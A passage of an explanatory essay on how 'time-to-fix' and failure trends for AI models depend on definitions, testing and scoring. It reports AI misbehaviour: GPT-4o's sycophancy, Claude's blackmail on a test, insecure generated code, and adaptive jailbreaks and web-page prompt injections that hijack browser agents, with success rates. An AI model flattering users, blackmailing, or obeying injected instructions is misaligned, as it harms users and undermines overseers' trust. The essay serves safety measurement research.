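| Rate below 1% for 90 days | Never | |
| 95% upper bound below 0.1% | Never | |

One company could truthfully say that it fixed this failure in two days, and another could say that the same failure is still open.

The gap matters because users can keep getting bad answers after the failure counts as fixed. If people send 1,000 variants a day, the model gives about 4,260 bad answers in the first 100 days. Of those, 91% come after the reported prompt is fixed on day 2, about 34% after the failure rate falls below 5% on day 14, and 2% after it falls below 1% on day 60. From day 100, the new version adds 20 bad answers a day.

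Most of the dates in the table assume that the developer knows the true rates, but in practice a developer can only estimate them from tests. On day 14, a test of 300 variants would find about nine failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be slightly above 5%. A developer who requires the bound to be below 5% would have to run a larger test or leave the failure open until day 60.

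The test that allows no failures has the opposite weakness. On day 60, it rejects a good repair 45% of the time. If the developer repeats it every week, the repair will probably pass within a week or two, and the recorded time-to-fix becomes 67 or 74 days, even though the model hasn't changed since day 60. A single test of 773 variants that allows up to three failures gives the same assurance that the failure rate is below 1%, and the repair would have a 93% chance of passing it on day 60.

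The true failure rate never falls below 0.2%, so no amount of testing could correctly put its upper bound below 0.1%. Even so, about one in 400 tests of 3,000 variants would find no failures by chance.

### Failures that close by chance

A team can also record a fix by chance when nobody has repaired the failure. A team that reruns a prompt with a 5% failure rate 20 times every Monday has a 36% chance of a clean batch each week, so it needs about 2.8 batches (1/0.36) on average to close the report. If the first batch comes a week after the report, the average recorded time-to-fix is 20 days.

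| True failure probability, never repaired | Chance that a batch of 20 passes | Average number of batches | Average recorded time-to-fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 | 9 days |
| 5% | 36% | 2.8 | 20 days |
| 10% | 12% | 8.2 | 58 days |
| 20% | 1.2% | 87 | 20 months |

These times measure how rare each failure is and contain no information about repairs. A company whose remaining failures are mostly rare would appear to fix them quickly, even if its engineers did nothing.

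A waiting period with continued testing mostly solves this. If the team requires 13 clean weekly batches in a row, which takes about 90 days, an unrepaired 5% failure would pass about once in 600,000 attempts. But the rule would also reject many good repairs. A prompt that now fails only 0.2% of the time would pass all 13 batches 59% of the time.

Pooling the weekly results would be better. At 60 runs a week, 13 weeks give 780 runs, enough to keep the upper bound on the failure rate below 1% even with three failures. A prompt repaired to a 0.2% failure rate would pass this test 93% of the time, and the unrepaired prompt would almost never pass.

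### Failures that are still open

Some failures will still be open when the records end. For these *censored cases*, only a minimum time-to-fix is known. If a failure was reported 50 days before the records end and is still open then, its time-to-fix is more than 50 days.

Suppose a company has recorded ten failures. It fixed five, after 5, 12, 20, 40 and 60 days. The other five are still open after 15, 30, 50, 90 and 120 days. If the company leaves out the open cases, the median time-to-fix is 20 days. That is much too low, because failures that take a long time to fix are the most likely to be left out. Counting the open cases as fixed on the last day of the records gives a median of 35 days, which is still too low.

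The usual solution is a *survival curve*, which medical researchers use to show how many patients are still alive at each point after a treatment. For failures, the curve shows the share still open. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to estimate it in 1958:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every day tᵢ, up to day t, on which a fix occurred

Here dᵢ is the number of failures fixed on that day, and nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before it. A failure still open when its record ends counts in nᵢ until then and is never counted as fixed.

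| Day | Open and under observation just before | Fixed | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 37% |

Before day 20, the company has fixed two failures, and a third has left the calculation because its record ends on day 15. One of the remaining seven closes on day 20, so the share still open falls to 80% × 6/7, or 69%. The curve first drops below half on day 60, so the estimated median is 60 days, three times the median from closed cases alone. Only three failures remain in the calculation by then, so the estimate is very rough.

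The method assumes that cases with short records would have closed at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable when a record is short only because someone reported the failure recently, but less so when it is short because the company withdrew the model. If companies tend to withdraw models whose failures are hard to fix, those failures leave the calculation early and the curve makes fixes look faster than they are. A failure that carries over to the replacement model should stay on the record as the same open case.

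Each definition of "fixed" produces its own curve from the same failures. The invented failure with the filter would lower a reported-prompt curve on day 2, but it would stay open on a 0.1% upper-bound curve for as long as the company kept records. Under strict definitions, fewer than half of the failures may ever close, in which case the company would have no median time-to-fix to report. It can still publish the share of failures still open after, for example, 90 days.

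A waiting period also delays the curve. If a fix counts only after 90 days, no failure can close in its first 90 days, and every failure repaired in the last 90 days of the records counts as open.

### Failures that come back

The invented failure met the 1% definition on day 60 and stopped meeting it on day 100. This is a recurrence, and the record depends on how the company treats it. If the records end on day 160, they could show any of these:

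| What the company does on day 100 | What the record shows on day 160 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the return | One failure, fixed in 60 days |
| Reopens the old case | One failure, open for 160 days |
| Opens a new case | One failure fixed in 60 days, and another open for 60 days |

Reopening the case seems best when the failure, its scope and the threshold are the same as before, but it counts 40 fairly good days as bad ones. To account for this, the company can draw a second survival curve that starts at each fix and shows how long fixes last. The invented failure would add a 40-day fix to that curve, and fixes that still hold when the records end would be censored.

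How long a fix appears to last depends on how much testing is done afterward. After day 100, a weekly test of 20 variants has a 33% chance of finding a failure, so it takes three weeks on average to find one. A test of 300 variants would almost certainly find one the first time. A company that tests less will seem to have longer-lasting repairs because it discovers recurrences later.

It isn't always clear whether a failure has returned or a new one has appeared. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its code for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, so the most probable token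 could again be dropped. The failure had returned after eight months if it is defined by the model's behavior, but it was a new failure if it is defined by its cause.

A failure can also carry over from one model to the next because nobody considered it worth fixing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Its use rose even more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI then withdrew the personality, removed a training signal that rewarded such words and filtered its training data.

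GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI gave it an instruction to curb the goblins. The failure is harmless, but its time-to-fix is hard to state. The measurement could start with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 and end with the instruction or the first model trained on the filtered data.

### The fix times that companies have published

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used the timelines of about 1,400 disclosures of security holes in ordinary software and found that the time from report to fix had not shifted noticeably by 2026. No AI company seems to publish comparable timelines for fixing its models' behaviour. The only records are occasional accounts of single incidents, written by the companies themselves.

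OpenAI describes a failure from April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

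Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding tool worse in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write shorter answers.

| Incident | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | 24 April, rollout begins | About 29 April, old version restored | 5 |
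| Claude misrouting, 2025 | 5 August | 4 September, fix deployed | 30 |
| Claude producing stray characters, 2025 | 25 August | 2 September, change reversed | 8 |
| Claude token-selection bug, 2025 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September, change reversed | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | 4 March | 7 April, setting reversed | 34 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, 2026 | 26 March | 10 April, bug patched | 15 |
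| Claude Code, shorter answers, 2026 | 16 April | 20 April, instruction removed | 4 |

In all seven cases, the measured time-to-fix ends when the company ships a patch or reverses a change. None of the accounts includes a failure rate after the repair, so readers can't tell whether the model met a threshold or paraphrase definition of a fix on that date. OpenAI could hardly have reported one, because its pre-release checks did not measure sycophancy at the time. Its rollback returned GPT-4o to an earlier, unknown level of sycophancy, and people at the company had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

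A test-based rule might not have done better. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting in 2025 and at first did not reproduce those reported in 2026. A company that counted a failure as fixed once those tests passed would have recorded a time-to-fix of zero while users were still complaining. The instruction to write shorter answers had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed it after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

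These incidents are also among the easiest failures to fix. The company had caused each one with a recent change, so it knew the starting date and could usually reverse the change. A model that has always invented legal citations has no earlier good version to restore. Fix times of 4 to 34 days are therefore a poor guide to how long harder failures take to fix.

### Coding weaknesses first reported in 2021

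Security flaws in AI-written code are a stubborn failure with a long public record. In 2021, researchers tested GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, on unfinished programs where it would be easy to introduce well-known security weaknesses, such as letting an attacker insert commands into a database query. About 40% of the code Copilot wrote was vulnerable.

Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, reran part of that test on newer models that anyone can download. They used the 17 Python scenarios that software could check automatically, and corrected mistakes in four of them. They ran each scenario 25 times on 15 models and used the program CodeQL to check the code for the relevant weakness. Between 10.4% and 37.4% of the valid code was vulnerable, even though some of the models came out almost four years after the original report.

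By any strict threshold, this failure is still open, but how long it has been open depends on what counts as a case. If the case is "AI models write insecure code in these scenarios", it had been open for about four years when Vallez and colleagues published. If each model is a separate case that starts on its release date, the newest case had been open for only a few months. Under the second definition, an industry that released new models often would always have recent open failures, even if every model had the same weakness.

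Vallez and colleagues conclude that there is effectively no process for reporting and patching such weaknesses. Their results show that the weaknesses persist, but are weaker evidence of why. The companies that made these models may never have received a report, or may have known and decided that safer code wasn't worth a loss in usefulness. The paper suggests that this trade-off has prevented effective patching.

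The average also hides large differences between scenarios. In another experiment, Vallez and colleagues rewrote the 17 scenarios as plain English requests, added ten rewordings of each and ran them on seven of the models. They scored each scenario from 0 to 10, based on how severe the weakness was, how often it appeared and how likely people were to use each wording. All seven models scored zero in two scenarios and about 7 in a third, which tested whether an attacker could reach files outside the intended folder. A developer could reasonably close the first two and leave the third open.

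A version of CodeLlama produced vulnerable code in all 25 runs of one request for a small web application and in none of the runs of a nearly identical request. With the first wording, the model set up its page templates by hand, without the protection that stops an attacker from inserting code into the page. With the second, it used a standard function that includes this protection. If a user had reported the first wording, a developer could have met the reported-prompt definition by switching to the second, without changing the model.

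CodeQL looks only for specific patterns, so it may have missed some weaknesses. Vallez and colleagues did not test the leading commercial systems. They also did not retest Copilot, so their study gives no time-to-fix for the product that prompted the original report.

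## How the definition changes failure trends

A failure trend compares fix times or failure rates between periods. The same events can look like progress or decline, depending on the definition of "fixed."

### One hundred reports a year

Suppose a company receives 100 failure reports in year 1 and another 100 in year 3, and follows each for 90 days. It records the day the reported prompt first passes 20 reruns and the day the model meets the 1% threshold for a paraphrase fix.

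| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the reported prompt passes | 10 days | 2 days |
| Paraphrase fixes by day 15 | 12 | 20 |
| By day 30 | 30 | 29 |
| By day 60 | 52 | 36 |
| By day 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Median time to a paraphrase fix, closed cases only | 30 days | 15 days |
| The same median, counting open cases | 57 days | Not reached |

The company could truthfully announce that it now blocks reported prompts five times as fast and has halved its median repair time, even though 60 of the 100 failures are still open after 90 days, up from 40.

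The closed-case median fell largely because slow repairs dropped out of it. The company completed 30 repairs after day 30 in year 1, but only 11 in year 3. It also fixed some failures faster, with 20 fixed by day 15 in year 3, up from 12 in year 1. No single median shows both changes, so the company should publish the share of failures still open at several ages.

The fall from 60 fixes to 40 is probably not due to chance. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear about once in 200 comparisons. With only 20 reports a year, the same proportions would be 12 and 8 fixes, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

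Even a real fall in the fix rate doesn't prove that the company's engineers got worse, because the mix of reports may have changed. Suppose that in year 1 the company fixed 45 of 50 failures that were easy to fix and 15 of 50 that were hard. By year 3, it caught most easy failures before release, so only 10 of the 100 reports were easy. It fixed all 10, along with 30 of the 90 hard ones. Its success rate rose from 90% to 100% on easy failures and from 30% to 33% on hard ones, yet the total number fixed fell from 60 to 40. To show this, the company would have to sort reports by difficulty when they arrive, before anyone knows which ones it will fix.

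Fixes in the latest period can also look faster than they were. A report that arrives ten days before the records end counts as fixed only if the fix took ten days or less. If the company published a median each quarter using only reports received and fixed in that quarter, the year 1 figure would be about 23 days instead of 30.

### When the test gets stricter

A company that improves its testing can make its record look worse. If it attempted 100 repairs in a year and each failure still occurred in 1% of runs afterward, it would count about 82 as fixed if it required 20 clean runs, but only about 5 if it required 300.

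The stricter test can hide better repairs. Suppose that in year 1, half of 100 repairs leave a failure rate of 1% and half leave 0.1%. If the company tests each repair with 20 runs, about 90 pass. In year 2, 80 of 100 repairs leave a rate of 0.1% and the rest leave 1%, but the company now requires 300 clean runs, and about 60 pass. The number of recorded fixes falls from 90 to 60. If the company had applied the 300-run test in both years, the number would have risen from about 40 to 60.

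This comparison requires the old models, or at least an overlap period in which the company uses both tests. OpenAI provided such an overlap in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to the card, recent models scored close to perfectly on the old set of requests for forbidden content, so the company built a harder set and warned readers to expect lower scores. It published scores on both and said it would soon drop the old set. Anyone who later joins the old scores to the new ones without noticing the switch will see what looks like a sharp drop in safety in a single release.

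### A fixed set of known prompts

Keeping the test unchanged avoids that problem but can overstate improvement. Suppose a developer saves 500 prompts that failed in year 1 and reruns them on every new version. After two years of training on similar examples, the failure rate on that set has dropped from 30% to 2%. Each year, an outside tester writes 500 new variants, and the failure rate on those stays at 10%. Despite the improvement on the saved set, a user who words a question in a new way is as likely as before to get a bad answer.

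*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, gives two reasons why models become "seemingly safe" on old test sets. Developers fix the model's responses to prompts that used to cause failures, and the test data can leak into training. Similarly, Anthropic's training reduced Claude's blackmail rate to zero on one test, but other misbehaviour continued elsewhere.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how little a fixed set of attacks can reveal about browser agents, which are models that use websites on a person's behalf. It hid malicious instructions in web pages for 1,024 tasks. It first tried the original instructions, then let an automated attacker revise them, for up to 64 attempts per task.

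| Model | Original instructions succeed | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |

Sonnet 5 looks more than three times as vulnerable as Kimi K2 on the original instructions, but it is by far the safest of the three models against an attacker who adapts. Extra attempts explain some of the rise in attack success, but not most of it. If Kimi K2's average chance of failing were 0.59% on every attempt, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed on at most about 31% of tasks.

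A similar gap appears in safety filters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 57.2 points lower on newly written prompts than on public ones, while another, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, scored only 6.5 points lower. Some filters may have learned the public prompts, but the purpose of the new prompts was also better disguised, which may have made them harder.

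Fixed prompt sets may sometimes understate progress. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Gemma with 400 fixed prompts, run once, and with prompts that software evolved against each model. The harmful-answer rates were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% on the fixed prompts, and 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% on the evolved ones. Between the first generation and the fourth, the rate barely changed on the fixed set (about 21 failures and 18) but fell by more than 40% on the evolved prompts. That fall is only suggestive, because there were just three repeats for each model. The third generation had the highest rate under both methods, which a comparison of only the first and last models would miss.

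### Counting reports

The number of failure reports doesn't reliably track how often a model fails. Suppose a chatbot answers a million dosage questions in a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If one in ten of the people affected complains, the company receives 100 reports. The next year, the company halves the failure rate, but the number of questions triples and a news story doubles the share of affected people who complain. The company then receives 300 reports, even though the model fails half as often per question.

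The number of failures found also depends on how well people search for them. In July 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts helped design. It counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks produced 385 and 231, though there were half as many of them. A company that hired better testers could therefore report a sixfold rise in jailbreaks from one year to the next, even if its model hadn't changed.

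A raw count of failures can mislead, so it helps to divide by the number of attempts. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports more than 62,000 harmful behaviours from 22 models in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of about 3.4%. But attempts can also become more effective as testers learn from each other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest to hijack AI agents in which successes against three of the models began to climb more steeply after between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because participants found a strategy that worked and reused it. The measured rate for those models would have been lower if the contest had stopped at 4,000 attempts.

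### When two rates are comparable

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They write mainly about comparing models and attack methods, but the argument also applies to comparing one model at two dates, since developers use these rates to claim that a repair made a system safer.

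They treat each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests the test represents, what the attacker can do, and how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict. Two rates can then be meaningfully compared under two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities are themselves worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.
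- **Measurement validity:** each measured rate is an accurate estimate of its own probability.

Statistical significance is not enough to meet either condition. A trial could enrol a million patients and still be comparing different lengths of survival.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, which gave success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers had sampled 392 answers to each request and selected the one most likely to count as a success, while for the second they had sampled only one. A request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time will do so at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 requests from another study to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one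 answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the other study had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

A trend can also mix rates measured over different numbers of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injections succeed about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be about 7% per attempt. A rise from 7% one year to 50% the next could therefore come from counting ten attempts instead of one, with no change in the model.

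A measurement can be invalid because of the prompts or the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 supposedly harmful requests, they found harmless ones, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities asked for an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. If a developer trained a model to refuse all ten, the model's safety score would improve, but users would lose mostly legitimate answers.

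A judge can distort a comparison when its error rates differ between the systems it scores. In one paper's illustration, two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge scores 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, while the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. If the first system were last year's model and the second were this year's, the model would appear to have gotten worse.

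There is evidence that judges behave this way. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, scored the same runs with an AI judge and with a fixed rule. Across all models, the attack success rate was 19.6% under the judge and 15.4% under the rule. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was much wider, at 29.9% and 16.2%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two Claude models. Under a fixed rule, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

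A trend can still be correct when some of these demanding conditions aren't met. A judge that makes the same mistakes at both dates will usually get the size of a change wrong but its direction right, provided that it flags failures more often than good answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system, which would show whether its mistakes have changed. They also warn that a bad comparison usually can't be repaired afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed logs.

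### Published series from 2025 and 2026

No published series seems to track fixes the way the invented company did. The closest substitutes measure how hard it is to make models misbehave, or how often they misbehave on a chosen set of prompts.

| Series | What counts as a failure | What counts as an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, expert effort | A universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's | Experts need more time to find one |
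| OpenAI, challenging prompts | An answer that breaks company policy, on conversations that earlier models handled badly | A larger share of answers complies |
| OpenAI, ordinary traffic | A policy-breaking answer when a model replays recent conversations | A smaller share of answers breaks policy |
| FAR.AI, cost of attack | An attack that works on over three-quarters of requests in a subject area | Finding one costs more money |

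The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts broke through the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, and needed over 7 hours for the second. The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

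That is good evidence of progress in one area, but it compares only two systems, each attacked once. The experts got into the first with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time other people had spent inventing it. For the second, they had to invent a new one. If "fixed" means that no universal jailbreak exists, nothing improved, because the institute has found one in every system it has tested. The institute cautions that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured.

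In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the UK AI Security Institute's attack team, calls the time needed to jailbreak a model a "pretty rough metric". His team needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He adds that attackers develop better methods whenever defenders improve. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this can reduce the expert hours needed even if the safeguards stay the same, so a future fall in the series might reflect better attackers.

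*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier 7-hour figure was for biological misuse, so putting the two in one series would misleadingly show a slight decline.

OpenAI tests several models on the same prompts, which makes its figures easier to compare. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable answers on challenging harassment prompts rose from 70.6% for GPT-5.1 to 82.2% for GPT-5.5, with scores of 81.0% and 79.0% for the models in between. GPT-5.5 therefore failed on 17.8% of these prompts, but when it replayed ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that only about 0.056% of its answers might break the harassment policy. The two rates differ by a factor of about 300 because OpenAI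 built the challenging set from cases that earlier models had handled badly. Neither rate is wrong, but comparing one from last year with the other from this year would give a very misleading trend.

The same document shows two ways in which scoring can create a trend. The share of acceptable answers on hate speech fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The company also began to adjust its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because longer answers tend to earn more points. The adjustment moved GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five models listed, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9. OpenAI recalculated the older models' scores, so readers can still follow the trend.

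OpenAI's figures for sycophancy are more reassuring because two kinds of measurement show similar drops. Between GPT-4o and the main GPT-5 model, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell by 64%. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning what that scorer rewards.

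In the only edition of FAR.AI's series by July 2026, the search cost about $58 to break Grok 4.5 and about $278 to break Gemini. It never broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI gives their cost as "above $14,200". Leaving out those two models gives an average of $168. If Google then repaired Gemini so well that the search couldn't break it either, the average would fall to $58, and a large improvement in safety would look like a fall in the cost of an attack.

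Whether failures appear to rise or fall can also depend on the starting model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt injections were succeeding less often over time. *INFUSE* gives some support to this, since attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4. But they succeeded only 8.4% of the time on GPT-5-Nano, a small model released alongside GPT-5, so the rate rises by half if the comparison with GPT-5.4 starts there.

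### What a trend has to publish

A reader needs at least seven pieces of information to interpret a trend in fixes. The example shows how a company might provide this information for failures involving wrong medicine doses.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The prompts, model versions and settings that the figure covers | Dosage questions in English and Spanish, with the settings that app users get |
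| Scorer | Who or what judges the answers, and its error rates on each model | An AI judge that catches 90% of wrong doses on both models, with a pharmacist checking every answer it flags |
| Number of runs | Prompts, runs per prompt and failures, for every period | 1,500 variants, one run each, 4 failures |
| Threshold | The rate that counts as fixed, and whether the measured rate or the upper bound must be below it | 95% upper bound below 1% |
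| Variant set | Who wrote the variants, whether the developer saw them, and which ones are new | 1,500 new variants a year from an outside firm, reported separately from 300 old ones |
| Waiting period | How long a repair must hold, and which date the company records | 90 days with monthly tests, recorded from the first pass |
| Open and recurring cases | The share still open at several ages, and what happens when a failure returns | Share open 30, 90 and 180 days after the first report, with a returning failure reopening its old case |

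If the company changes any of these, it should publish results for at least one period under both the old and new rules. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the model changed or the measurement did.
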